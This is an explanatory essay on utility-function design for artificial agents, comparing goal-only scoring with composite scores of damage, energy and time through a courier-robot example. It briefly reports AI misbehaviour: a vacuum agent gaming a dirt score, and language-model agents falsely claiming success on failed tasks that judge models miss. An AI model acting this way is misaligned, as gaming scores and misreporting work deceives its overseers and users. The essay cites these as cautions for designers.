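# Designing utility functions for artificial agents: scoring only the goal, or scoring damage, energy, goals and time together

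## What a utility function is, and a courier robot to test designs on

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome of an agent's behavior, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The idea comes from economics and decision theory, and artificial intelligence researchers adopted it to specify what a machine should aim for. An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, a trading program, or a language model that can run commands on a computer. Whoever builds an agent has to decide, explicitly or by default, which results are better than others and by how much. The designer can score only the goal (1 if the agent reached it, 0 if it did not) or also subtract points for damage, energy use and time, and this choice changes what the agent does.

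### Outcomes, plans and expected utility

An outcome is a full description of a run, including what happened along the way. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, call this a chronicle, a complete record of the state of the world over time for one way the plan might play out. Two runs of a delivery robot that both end with the parcel on the right desk are different outcomes if the robot knocked over a lamp in one of them.

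An agent rarely knows which outcome it will get. What it chooses is a plan, and a plan amounts to a probability distribution over outcomes. To score a plan, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of that outcome under the plan, and adds up the products. The total is the plan's expected utility:

EU(plan) = Σ U(outcome) × P(outcome | plan)

The agent then picks the plan with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes this rule as the orthodox theory of choice under uncertainty.

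The chapter *Planning with Uncertainty* in David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* describes a robot that has to reach the mail room and may slip and fall down the stairs. The robot can wear pads, which add weight and make a fall less severe but no less likely. On a scale from 0 to 100, the chapter assigns a utility of 95 to arriving by the short way in pads without an accident, and 35 to falling in pads. It doesn't specify the chance of a fall. If that chance is 0.1, the expected utility of going the short way in pads is 0.1 × 35 + 0.9 × 95 = 89, and the robot should prefer this plan to any with a lower expected utility.

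No single run is worth 89, because the robot either falls or it doesn't. In *Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence II*, an early attempt to apply this arithmetic to robot planning, Feldman and Sproull write that someone who searches for plans by expected utility does "not guarantee good outcomes, only good strategies."

### Why one number can be enough

Averaging amounts of money ignores people's attitudes to risk. LaValle (2020), in *Comparing rewards*, offers three choices: 1,000 euros for certain; a fair coin toss for 2,000 euros or nothing; and a gamble that pays 3,000 euros with probability 2/3 and loses 3,000 with probability 1/3. Each is worth 1,000 euros on average, but hardly anyone would call them equivalent. If a designer put euros straight into the formula, the agent would rank all three equally. The same problem arises with minutes, battery charge or anything else with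 a natural unit. The designer can keep the formula and change the numbers so that they already reflect the client's attitude to risk.

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed when such numbers exist. Their theorem starts with only preferences between gambles, which must meet four conditions. LaValle (2020) explains each condition in one line in *Axioms of rationality*.

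- Completeness: faced with any two gambles, the designer prefers one of them or is indifferent. "You must be able to make up your mind."
- Transitivity: whoever likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C. The usual argument is that someone whose preferences ran in a circle would pay a little to trade up, accept the other swaps around the circle, and end up with the original item and less money.
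- Independence: blending the same third gamble into both options, in the same proportion, leaves the preference as it was. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. LaValle's gloss is "There is no heaven or hell", meaning that no outcome is so good or so bad that the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

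Preferences meet these four conditions if and only if some utility function exists whose expected value ranks every gamble just as the preferences do. (The proof is secure: *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2018) sets it out in a form that a computer can check.)

The proof also shows how to assign the numbers, which may be the more useful part for a designer. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, demonstrate the method with four outcomes. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. For any outcome in between, continuity guarantees a probability p at which getting that outcome for certain is exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. That p is the outcome's utility. So the 35 that Poole and Mackworth give to a padded fall means that the designer would be equally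 happy with that fall or with a gamble that has a 35% chance of the best outcome and a 65% chance of the worst.

The scale of a utility function is arbitrary. A designer can multiply all the utilities by the same positive number, or add the same constant to each, and the agent will make the same choices. The ratios between differences in utility stay fixed, for instance how many times more utility the robot loses from a fall than from a delay.

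Real people do not reliably meet the four conditions. The best-known case is the Allais paradox, which the older edition of Poole and Mackworth's chapter *Preferences and Utility* gives in this form. Option A is a million dollars for certain. Option B is a 10% chance of 2.5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Option C is an 11% chance of 1 million and otherwise nothing, and option D a 10% chance of 2.5 million and otherwise nothing. Many people prefer A to B and also D to C. But take the shared 89% out of the first pair, and preferring A means that

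0.11 × U(1 million) > 0.10 × U(2.5 million) + 0.01 × U(nothing)

while preferring D means the reverse. No utility function fits both answers. A designer who interviews a client about gambles can therefore come away with answers that nothing will represent, and then has to go back to the client or give up an axiom. Poole and Mackworth side with the axioms. A theory that matches human choices better, they argue, need not be the best one for an artificial agent, although an agent that deals with people had better know how people choose.

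Completeness can be criticized for a different reason. The textbook defends it by arguing that an agent must act, and that in acting it prefers one thing to another, whether or not anyone intended it to. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes being indifferent between two things from having no preference at all, which some philosophers think is the case with justice and mercy. So the fact that the robot must do something doesn't show that its designer had a view about what it should do.

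### A score for the run, or a reward for each step

The utilities so far score whole runs. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, a reward function usually scores each step, and the total over the run serves as the utility. Reinforcement learning researchers call this total the return, while control engineers flip its sign and call it cost, as Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. Knox and colleagues mostly analyze the function for the whole run because they find its consequences easier to see than those of a per-step reward.

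Adding up the rewards for each step gives the utility of a run, but it is harder to derive step rewards from the utility of a run. Bowling and colleagues show that a designer can always define the reward for a step as the utility of the history with that step minus the utility of the history without it, and that these rewards add up to the right total. However, the reward may then depend on everything that has happened so far. Suppose a client minds the first scratch on a wall but not the second, since the wall needs repainting anyway. The reward for scratching the wall then depends on whether the robot has scratched it before, so the system has to keep a record of earlier scratches.

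A reward that depends only on the latest step (a Markov reward) requires a fifth condition in addition to the four. The simplest version, without discounting of later rewards, concerns two histories, each with probability one half. If one extra step is added at the start of one of them, the agent must be indifferent to which history gets it, even if it strongly prefers one history to the other. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reach a similar result in stages. If the past never affects how the agent compares possible futures from a given state, each step has a reward and a multiplier on everything that follows. A plain sum of rewards requires a stronger condition.

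These results bear on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which holds that everything people mean by goals can be thought of as maximizing an expected total of rewards. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the hypothesis gives up on goals whose parts can't be compared. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites earlier work which found that each way of defining a task it considered allows some task that no Markov reward captures. A function over whole runs is therefore more general than step rewards, and a designer who starts with step rewards has already accepted some restrictions on the goals the agent can have.

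### The courier robot

Delivery robots are a common example in this literature. The one in Poole and Mackworth's *Prototypical Applications* carries parcels and coffee around a laboratory with a hazardous stairway, and its designer has to specify how to trade speed against safety. To compare designs, a simpler courier robot is enough, with one parcel to deliver and four possible plans: stay parked; take the corridor; take the stairs, which are faster but riskier; or go carefully, checking repeatedly.

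| Plan | Chance of delivery | Chance of damage | Energy (units) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor | 0.90 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Stairs | 0.95 | 0.10 | 3 | 5 |
| Careful | 0.96 | 0 | 9 | 60 |

These are made-up numbers for a made-up machine. A run costs the same energy and time whether or not it succeeds.

We can score the plans in two ways. The first, the goal indicator, gives an outcome 1 if the parcel arrives and 0 if it does not, so a plan's expected utility is its chance of delivery. Haddawy and Hanks report that only a utility function with two values, high if the goal holds at the end and low if it does not, guarantees that the plan more likely to reach the goal has the higher expected utility. Much of the field once judged plans by the goal alone. In three planning conferences from the 1990s, Haddawy and Hanks found 67 papers with planning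 algorithms and a clear definition of success, and 55 of them defined success as reaching the goal and nothing else.

The other scoring is a composite utility, which combines several factors in one number. Here it gives 100 for delivery and subtracts 200 for damage, 2 for each unit of energy and 0.5 for each minute. Feldman and Sproull had already used this kind of function in their example of a hungry monkey, which gets 200 for a meal of bananas, minus 20 for climbing on a box, 5 for the effort of eating and 1 for each unit of distance it walks. Some of the boxes are cardboard and will collapse, so the monkey can use the function to weigh that risk against the walk. One of the boxes that requires a longer walk becomes the better choice once its chance of being wooden is more than 11 percentage points higher than that of the closer box. Real tasks involve more factors. For driving, Knox and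 colleagues list progress to the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle and the passengers' experience, among others.

| Plan | Goal indicator | Composite: delivery − damage − energy − time | Composite total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 − 0 − 0 − 0 | 0 |
| Corridor | 0.90 | 90 − 0 − 4 − 5 | 81 |
| Stairs | 0.95 | 95 − 20 − 6 − 2.5 | 66.5 |
| Careful | 0.96 | 96 − 0 − 18 − 30 | 48 |

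The composite totals are ordinary expected utilities. A corridor run scores 100 − 4 − 5 = 91 if it succeeds and −9 if it fails, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 91 + 0.1 × (−9) = 81. The table can list each factor separately only because the function is a plain sum, which is valid under a condition decision theorists call additive independence. A plain sum is also easy to score in steps, subtracting small amounts as the minutes pass and adding 100 when the robot hands over the parcel.

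The robot chooses the careful plan under the goal indicator and the corridor under the composite. Compared with the corridor, the careful plan raises the chance of delivery by six percentage points, which adds 6 to the composite score, but it takes 50 more minutes and 7 more units of energy, which together subtract 39. The goal indicator includes the 6 and leaves out the 39. It also ranks the stairs above the corridor, because a one-in-ten chance of breaking something doesn't affect whether the parcel arrives, so the goal-only robot would take the stairs if the careful plan were unavailable.

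The theorem can't settle which robot has the right utility function, because choosing by the expected value of either function satisfies all four conditions. Multiplying the goal indicator by 100 gives the composite function with the penalties for damage, energy and time set to zero, so a designer who cared only about delivery would be right to use the indicator. The theorem takes preferences as given, and the two designs differ on whether a slow delivery, or one that leaves something broken, is as good as a quick and clean one, and on whether the designer should try to put the difference into numbers.

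There are four main views on what to do about this. The first is to keep the goal indicator, because a short rule is easy to state and leaves no exchange rates between factors to get wrong. The second is to write the composite, so that the agent can weigh a little more risk against a little more speed as its designer would. The third is to take some factors out of the sum, either by capping the chance of damage or by ranking safety strictly above delivery, for which *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops a formal framework. Stuart Russell defends the fourth in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. He argues that designers can seldom write down an objective completely and correctly, so the machine should stay uncertain about the objective and infer it from people.

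## The case for scoring only whether the goal was reached

A designer who gives the courier robot 1 for a delivered parcel and 0 for anything else has very little to get wrong. Nobody has to decide how much a minute or a scratched wall should count against the score. The client can define success in one sentence, and anyone can check afterwards whether the parcel is on the desk. A goal also makes planning much easier, and it keeps the designer from dictating a method when only the result matters.

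### Goals make plans easier to find

According to Haddawy and Hanks, a goal in a planning system communicates the task, identifies what is relevant to it, and limits how far ahead the planner has to look.

Communication is the simplest of these benefits. The chapter *Intelligent Agents* in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* compares two automated taxis. One follows fixed rules about when to turn and when to go straight, which someone has to rewrite for each new destination. The other uses a model of how roads and brakes work to reach whatever destination it is given as a goal, so a passenger can redirect it by naming another place.

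Goals are also easy to check, which is much of the appeal of goal-only scoring today. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the share of tasks completed as the primary measure for language-model agents, and a program can typically verify completion by inspecting a database or running tests. Completion has to be verified from the actual outcome, not the agent's own report. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents that announced success when the records showed failure. In parts of one benchmark, agents did this in 45 to 48% of failed runs, and language models acting as judges were poor at detecting the false claims.

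Scoring only the goal lets a planner ignore irrelevant actions. Suppose the goal is "parcel on the desk". The planner searches for an action that would achieve this and finds "put the parcel down at the desk". That action requires the robot to be at the desk holding the parcel, so the planner searches for actions that would bring this about, and continues until it reaches conditions that already hold. This is called backward chaining. The planner never evaluates opening a window, because no step in the chain needs an open window. It can also stop once the parcel is on the desk, since nothing that happens afterwards affects the score.

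Haddawy and Hanks describe a planner that has no goal, only a black box that reports which of two complete outcomes is better. The planner must propose two whole plans, work out every way each could turn out, submit the results, discard the worse plan and start again. The black box doesn't show how to repair a bad plan or whether a partly built one is promising.

Scoring only the goal also has a computational benefit. Koenig, Muise and Sanner point out in *Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs* that with the usual goal-based objectives, the best next action depends only on the present situation, however the robot got there. Fast methods that solve a problem piece by piece rely on this. If the client's attitude to risk depends on how much energy the robot has used so far, the planner generally has to include the running total in its description of the situation, which makes the problem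 larger.

These conveniences probably explain why so many of the planning papers that Haddawy and Hanks surveyed, from conferences in 1992, 1994 and 1996, scored only the goal. Twelve papers did not, and eight of those used the kind of extended goal that Haddawy and Hanks recommend. The survey is stronger evidence of what researchers knew how to solve than of what clients wanted. Koenig and colleagues urge the field to adopt more realistic objectives for the sake of actual applications.

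The computational argument is also weaker than it seems, because backward chaining needs a goal in the utility function but allows other terms too. *Utility-Directed Planning* presents a planner that keeps backward chaining while giving credit for partial success and subtracting utility for the resources used.

### Score the result, not the method

Textbooks warn designers against rewarding behavior that merely looks useful. Russell and Norvig imagine a vacuum cleaner scored on how much dirt it picks up. A rational agent would maximize this score by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again, so they recommend scoring the clean floor instead. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their reinforcement learning textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto write that the reward is for communicating "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved." They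 give the example of a chess program rewarded for taking pieces, which might find ways to take them even at the cost of losing the game, so the designer should reward winning.

A goal indicator follows this advice automatically. It gives no points for intermediate steps, so the agent can't collect points by repeating them. (It also gives a learning agent nothing to go on until its first success, which is a serious problem when successes are rare.)

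But the same two textbooks also penalize agents for how they reach the goal, and I see no inconsistency in this. Russell and Norvig suggest that the vacuum cleaner might lose points for using electricity and making noise. Sutton and Barto describe a robot in a maze that loses a point for every time step before it escapes, and a robot arm that loses a small amount of reward for jerky movements.

In chess, taking pieces matters only as a means to winning, but a client who pays the electricity bill cares about electricity use in its own right. The advice is therefore a reason not to reward the courier for getting closer to the desk, but the designer can still subtract points for delay or damage. Russell and Norvig call goals a "crude binary distinction", because many routes will get a taxi to its destination and some are quicker, safer or cheaper than others.

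### When the chance of success is all that matters

Scoring only the goal is clearly right for a client who cares about nothing else. By Haddawy and Hanks's theorem it is reliably right only for such a client, because only a utility function with two values meets this condition for every pair of plans, where G is the goal:

if P(G | plan 1) > P(G | plan 2), then EU(plan 1) > EU(plan 2)

It is easy to see that two-valued functions satisfy the condition. Call the high value h and the low value l. Then

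EU(plan) = h × P(G) + l × (1 − P(G)) = l + (h − l) × P(G)

Since h is greater than l, expected utility goes up whenever the chance of reaching the goal goes up.

If the reward can take a third value, maximizing expected reward may no longer maximize the chance of reaching the goal. For chess, Sutton and Barto give 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Suppose a sharp opening wins with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses, while a solid opening wins with probability 0.3 and otherwise draws. A player who maximizes the chance of winning picks the sharp opening, even though its expected reward is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, compared with 0.3 for the solid one.

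The same thing happens with any difference in utility among the successes. If the client prefers a quick delivery to a slow one, the agent might have to choose between a plan that is certain to deliver slowly and a plan that delivers quickly with probability 1 − ε and otherwise fails. The slow plan always has the better chance of delivery. But as ε shrinks, the expected utility of the quick plan approaches the utility of a quick delivery, so for small enough ε it is higher than that of the slow plan. Differences among failures cause the same problem. If the client prefers a harmless failure to a broken lamp, staying parked has higher expected utility than a plan that has a small enough chance of delivery and otherwise breaks the lamp, even though staying parked has no chance of delivery.

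The theorem covers every possible pair of plans, but a particular robot may never face a pair on which the two rules disagree. If the courier could only stay parked or take the corridor, the goal indicator and the composite would give the same answer. A designer can rely on this agreement only after checking which plans are available.

In some tasks, only success or failure matters. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Utility-Based Planning*, describe a robot competing to find a coffee pot fastest, whose builder wants to win and doesn't care whether a losing robot comes second or last. The robot should then maximize its chance of winning, even if that means taking risks that would be foolish in an ordinary office.

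In an ordinary office, a robot that maximizes only the chance of delivery will accept any cost in energy, time or damage for any gain in probability. The courier would still pick the careful plan if that took a week and raised the chance of delivery only from the 0.95 of the stairs to 0.9501. (Alignment researchers tell a related story about an enchanted broom that keeps pouring water into a full cauldron.)

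Using cost to break ties hardly helps. Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, examine a rule that maximizes the chance of reaching the goal and then picks the lowest-cost of the tied plans. They prove that the rule can require an arbitrarily large extra cost for an arbitrarily small gain in probability. In their example, a person who wants to cross a river above a deadly waterfall can swim from any point on the bank or walk 10,000 meters upstream to a bridge. Each attempt to swim forward has a 20% chance of letting the current carry the person toward the waterfall, so swimming is less dangerous farther upstream. Under this rule, the person always walks to the bridge, however small the danger of swimming.

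Freire and Delgado show that a client can prefer every success to every failure, whatever the costs, and still trade a little reliability for much lower costs. Caring about the goal above all therefore doesn't require scoring only the goal. Their utility function adds a fixed bonus for success to a bounded utility for cost. If the bonus is larger than the range of the cost utility, the highest-cost success still beats the lowest-cost failure, but a plan with a slightly lower chance of success can score higher if its cost is much lower. This is a composite utility, so a designer who adopts it no longer scores only whether the goal was reached.

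Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, observe that goals give no basis for choosing among plans that are all sure to succeed, and no guidance at all when no plan is sure to succeed. If someone has locked the office and the courier cannot deliver, all four of its plans score 0 on the goal indicator, so staying parked scores the same as falling down the stairs.

### Four kinds of order that a simple goal cannot express

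Haddawy and Hanks list four things that people include in everyday instructions but that a designer can't express with a goal that either holds or fails at the end of a run.

- When the goal is met: "Have it there by noon, though a few minutes late would be all right." If only the end of the run counts, five past twelve is as good as noon, and so is midnight. An order to keep a room between 65 and 75 degrees all day fails for the same reason, because it concerns the whole day.
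- Trade-offs among goals: "Get me these three library books, or whichever ones are in." If the goal is to have all three, coming back with two is worth no more than coming back with none.
- Partial success: "Deliver three tons of rock. Two would still be useful, but less than that is no good to me." A single goal has to draw the line at two tons or at three, and either way it loses part of the order.
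- Incidental costs: "Run these errands, but go easy on the fuel." Two plans with the same chance of finishing the errands score the same, even if one burns twice as much.

The four overlap. Haddawy and Hanks note that saving fuel can count as a goal of using none, with credit for getting close.

A single errand can involve several of them. The University of Toronto course notes *2534 Lecture 2* explain why a designer should not simply specify behavior with goals, using the example of a robot fetching a drink for someone who likes coffee best, then orange juice, then tea. The natural goal is coffee. But there may be no coffee made, which would mean a 30-minute wait, and the robot has a 5% chance of damage in the coffee room, compared with 1% at the juice machine. If coffee is its only goal, the robot has no reason to bring back juice.

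### Putting more into the goal

Defenders of scoring only the goal can reply that the client wrote a poor goal. If the noon deadline and the lamp both matter, the goal should be "delivered by noon, with nothing damaged". The score is still 1 or 0, and the designer still has no weights to set.

Planning researchers can write time and energy limits into the goal itself. Koenig and colleagues describe a deadline as a utility function that is 1 within the limit and 0 beyond it, and the same form works for a lunar rover that has to reach a site before its energy runs out. For goals that cover a whole run, such as "always serve a customer within five minutes of a request", researchers use temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at some point in the future". The planner then has to keep track of more, such as the time and whether anything has broken, so scoring only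 the goal loses some of its computational convenience.

Here is how the courier's plans score on the richer goal, depending on when the robot sets out. The figure for the stairs is 0.95 × 0.90, which assumes that damage and failed delivery are independent.

| Plan | Leaves at 10:00 | Leaves at 11:30 | Leaves at 11:51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Stairs | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
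| Careful | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |

The reply works well at 11:30. The careful plan would miss the deadline and taking the stairs is too likely to break something, so the robot takes the corridor, as it did under the composite utility.

At 10:00, the careful plan fits comfortably before noon, so the robot again prefers it to the corridor, which uses much less energy. The designer could rule out the careful plan by adding a limit of, say, 5 units of energy. But the designer has to choose a number for each new limit, and a limit that suits one errand may not suit the next.

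If the robot takes the corridor at 11:51, it will deliver the parcel at 12:01, a minute late. It takes the stairs instead, accepting a one-in-ten chance of damage to be on time. This is the right choice if a van leaves at exactly noon, but a bad one if the client said noon because it was a round number.

A conjunction also stops guiding the robot once any part of it has failed. Suppose the goal is "delivered by noon, with nothing damaged", and the robot breaks a vase at 11:53. The goal can no longer be met, so everything the robot might do next scores 0, and it has no reason to finish the delivery or avoid further damage.

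Sometimes the client does want all-or-nothing scoring. Haddawy and Hanks give the example of a truck that must be fueled and loaded by 7 a.m., where doing only one of the two is worth little. The two-valued theorem still determines when such scoring is appropriate, since its proof requires only that outcomes be divided into successes and failures. A more detailed goal changes which outcomes count as successes, and scoring only that goal is safe if the client sees no important difference among the successes or among the failures.

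### Goals with an uncertain target

There is a more ambitious way to defend goals, which is to let the target itself be uncertain. Suppose the client needs the parcel for a meeting that could start at any moment in the next two hours, each equally likely. The goal is to deliver it before the meeting starts. The corridor takes 10 minutes, so a delivery by that route is in time with probability 110/120, and the plan scores 0.90 × 110/120 = 0.825. The careful plan scores 0.96 × 60/120 = 0.48. Every minute of delay now costs something, although the goal is still either met or missed. (The stairs score highest, at 0.91, because this goal leaves out damage.)

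Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, proved that any bounded utility function, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, can be read as the probability that a result meets some uncertain target, as long as the target is independent of the result. Maximizing expected utility and maximizing the chance of meeting that target therefore lead to the same choices. They think it is often better to talk about targets than utilities, because organizations find targets easier to formulate and monitor, and because a client then has to judge only probabilities.

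This is consistent with the two-valued theorem. A full description of the outcome now includes when the meeting started, and the utility of each fully described outcome is one of two values. The gradual decline appears when the designer averages over the unknown starting time.

But this equivalence is not enough to defend scoring only the goal. To use an uncertain target, the designer has to supply a probability for every possible deadline, which is the same information as a utility for every possible arrival time. This removes the original appeal of a goal, which was that the designer could state it in one sentence without choosing numbers that might be wrong. Many clients also simply prefer to get a parcel sooner, and have no meeting or other unknown deadline for the probabilities to describe.

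A utility function that covers several factors cannot always be restated in terms of uncertain targets. Tsetlin and Winkler (2006), in *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility*, found that the equivalence holds for some well-known classes of utility function but fails in general. A designer who cares about damage, energy and time together may therefore have preferences that no set of uncertain targets can reproduce.

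Wellman and Doyle defend goals more modestly, as a useful approximation to a client's preferences. On their definition, delivery is a goal if the client likes an outcome with delivery at least as much as an otherwise identical outcome without it. This fits how people give orders, since someone who asks for a parcel by noon doesn't mean that any run with a delivery is better than any run without one. But the definition only compares outcomes with the same damage, energy and time, and the courier's plans differ in all three. To choose between the corridor and the stairs, the robot also needs a measure of how much a broken lamp matters compared with a missed delivery.

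## The case for one function of damage, energy, goals and time

Any rule for choosing between the corridor and the stairs implies a penalty for damage, whether or not the designer writes it down. With the composite utility's other numbers held fixed, the stairs score 86.5 before any damage penalty and the corridor scores 81. The stairs carry a one-in-ten chance of damage, so they are the better plan only if the penalty for damage is less than 55 points. A designer who hard-codes "always take the corridor" makes the robot behave as if the penalty were at least 55, while the goal indicator makes it behave as if the penalty were zero. Decision theorists conclude that the designer should write the trade-off rate down, because the agent will act on some rate anyway and the client can read a written one and object to it.

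Rules that leave the exchange rate between damage and time unwritten can also conflict. Suppose one rule makes the robot spend 20 minutes to avoid a 1% chance of damage on the ground floor, while another stops it from spending 2 minutes to avoid a 1% chance of damage upstairs. Reversing both decisions would save 18 minutes and leave the expected number of breakages the same. Nobody would want these rules unless breakages upstairs were less serious, but a team could easily end up with them if different people wrote each one.

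Once the designer has set the charges, they can also check how much each one affects the choice of plan. The corridor stays the best plan until the charge for damage falls from 200 to 55. The careful plan overtakes it only if the charges for energy and time both fall below about 15% of their present values. A client therefore doesn't need to decide between a damage charge of 150 and one of 300, because the corridor is best either way. If someone has locked the office and no plan can deliver, the composite scores staying parked at 0, the corridor at −9, the stairs at −28.5 and the careful plan at −48, while the goal indicator scores all four at 0.

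Public health has the best-known written rate. Several countries compare treatments by their cost per quality-adjusted life year, which scores a year in full health as 1 and death as 0. Because the number is public, critics have been able to object that scoring a year of blindness below 1 treats blind people's lives as worth less.

### Three conditions, from weakest to strongest

With ten levels for each of the four factors, a designer would have 10,000 outcomes to score. In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out conditions on a client's preferences that let a designer build the whole utility function from one small function per factor.

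Preferential independence is the weakest condition. A factor meets it if the client ranks that factor's levels in the same order whatever levels the other factors are fixed at. Time meets this condition for the courier's client, who prefers ten minutes to twenty with or without damage. The robot's final location might not meet it, since a client could normally want the robot beside the desk but want it out in the corridor if it is leaking oil.

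Utility independence extends the requirement from certain outcomes to gambles. Suppose the client prefers a guaranteed arrival in 10 minutes to a coin toss between 5 and 20. If the robot is damaged, the same client might prefer the coin toss, because the repair shop closes in 8 minutes. Faster is still better in both cases, so preferential independence holds, but the damage has changed the client's attitude to risk, so time is not utility independent of damage. Damage is still utility independent of time, because at any given arrival time the client wants the lowest chance of damage.

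*Multiattribute Utility Theory* (Abdellaoui and Gonzales, 2013) describes a test for utility independence. The analyst offers a coin toss between two levels of one factor and asks which guaranteed level of that factor would be just as good, then repeats the question with the other factor fixed at different levels. If the answers agree within reasonable error, utility independence is a fair assumption.

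Additive independence is much more demanding. The client must care only about the chances for each factor taken separately, and be indifferent to which results occur together. Take two coin tosses:

- Heads, the parcel arrives and nothing breaks; tails, the parcel doesn't arrive and the robot is damaged.
- Heads, the parcel arrives but the robot is damaged; tails, the parcel doesn't arrive and nothing breaks.

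Both tosses give a 50% chance of delivery and a 50% chance of damage. Additive independence requires the client to be indifferent between them, but many clients would prefer the toss that can't result in both damage and a failed delivery.

Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, use health and wealth to show that utility independence doesn't guarantee additive independence. They assign a utility of 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to health alone, 1 to wealth alone and 0 to neither. A better chance of health is an improvement whether or not the person is wealthy, and the same goes for wealth, so each is utility independent of the other. But a gamble in which all four combinations are equally likely has an expected utility of 2, while an even chance of both or neither has 2.5. Additive independence fails because the expected utilities differ even though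 each gamble gives a one-half chance of health and a one-half chance of wealth.

### When a sum is wrong

Scale each factor's own function u to run from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best. Under additive independence, the composite utility is a weighted sum:

U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ, with weights that add up to 1

If the client's preferences meet only the weaker condition of mutual utility independence, meaning that every group of factors is utility independent of the rest, the function may need an interaction term. For two factors it is

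U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k k₁k₂u₁u₂, where k = [1 − (k₁ + k₂)] / (k₁k₂)

and for any number of factors it satisfies

1 + kU = (1 + kk₁u₁)(1 + kk₂u₂) … (1 + kkₙuₙ)

This is the multiplicative form. When the weights add up to 1, k is 0 and the weighted sum returns.

The courier's original composite subtracts 200 for damage whether or not the parcel arrives. But a broken robot may have the parcel locked inside it, so nobody else can deliver it. Suppose the client says this outcome is 100 points worse than the losses from damage and non-delivery added together.

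| Outcome (before energy and time) | Plain sum | With interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered, undamaged | 100 | 100 |
| Undelivered, undamaged | 0 | 0 |
| Delivered, damaged | −100 | −100 |
| Undelivered, damaged | −200 | −300 |

Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the plain sum has a weight of 1/3 on delivery and 2/3 on avoiding damage. With the interaction, the weights are 0.5 and 0.75, which add up to 1.25, so k is −2/3. Abdellaoui and Gonzales explain that the factors are substitutes if k is negative and complements if it is positive. Here delivery adds 200 points if the robot is damaged and only 100 if it isn't, because either success alone averts the worst outcome. The section *Factored Utility* in Poole and Mackworth's textbook gives an example of complements: a flight and a hotel room for the same trip, where one is of little use without the other.

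The interaction also requires the robot to know the chance that the delivery fails and the robot is damaged on the same trip. A plain sum requires only the separate chances of delivery and damage. If failure and damage on the stairs are independent, the chance of both is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, and the stairs lose half a point. If every failed delivery on the stairs results from a fall that also damages the robot, the chance is 0.05 and the stairs lose 5 points. With the original penalty for damage, the corridor scores higher in either case. But if the penalty were only 50, the plain sum would favor the stairs by 81.5 to 81, and the 5-point loss would reverse the choice.

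Bacchus and Grove show that a utility function can still be a sum over groups of factors when the groups are additively independent of one another. The courier's function could have one small table for delivery and damage together, plus separate terms for energy and time. Without mutual utility independence, the function quickly becomes harder to specify. If each factor is utility independent of the rest but groups of factors are not, a four-factor function can have 15 coefficients, one for each factor and each combination of factors.

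### Goals plus resources

Haddawy and Hanks built a model for planning systems on these conditions. It has one utility function for each goal and one more for resources such as time, fuel, money and wear on equipment. In its additive version,

U = k₁UG₁ + k₂UG₂ + … + kₙUGₙ + k_R U_R

where UG₁ measures how well the run satisfies the first goal and U_R measures how well it conserves resources. The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate, for instance how much of one goal the agent should give up for more of another, or how much fuel it should burn.

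Each goal can have degrees of success. For the order "put block B on a red block", Haddawy and Hanks give 1 if B is on a red block, 0.7 if it is on something that isn't red, and 0 if it is on nothing. A designer who wants all-or-nothing scoring can still use it within a single goal, as with the truck that is useless unless it is both fueled and loaded.

The model allows goals that interfere with each other, which are the subject of much planning research. Haddawy and Hanks give the example of a truck that should be at the depot by noon and should also be clean, when the only road is muddy. No plan can achieve both goals because of the road, but the client may still value a clean truck equally whether or not it arrives on time, and utility independence requires only this.

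Checking whether real preferences satisfy the model is harder. Haddawy and Hanks concede that for many problems even a simplified check of mutual utility independence would be impossible. In practice, an analyst asks the client about a few cases and then asks some general questions, so the plain sum is usually an approximation that nobody has fully tested.

The model answers much of the worry that a planner can't use a utility function to guide its search. A planner called PYRRHUS chains backward from the goals as usual, and uses the resource terms to calculate the best and worst scores a partial plan could reach once completed. It discards the plan if its best possible score is below another plan's worst. In tests on 13 cargo-delivery problems, finding the best plan was sometimes easier than finding any plan that reached the goal, particularly with early deadlines that every plan would miss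 to some extent. It was consistently harder when the deadline was so late that any sensible plan would meet it. A second planner, DRIPS, which also handles uncertainty, found the best of 41 delivery plans by calculating the expected utility of only 12.

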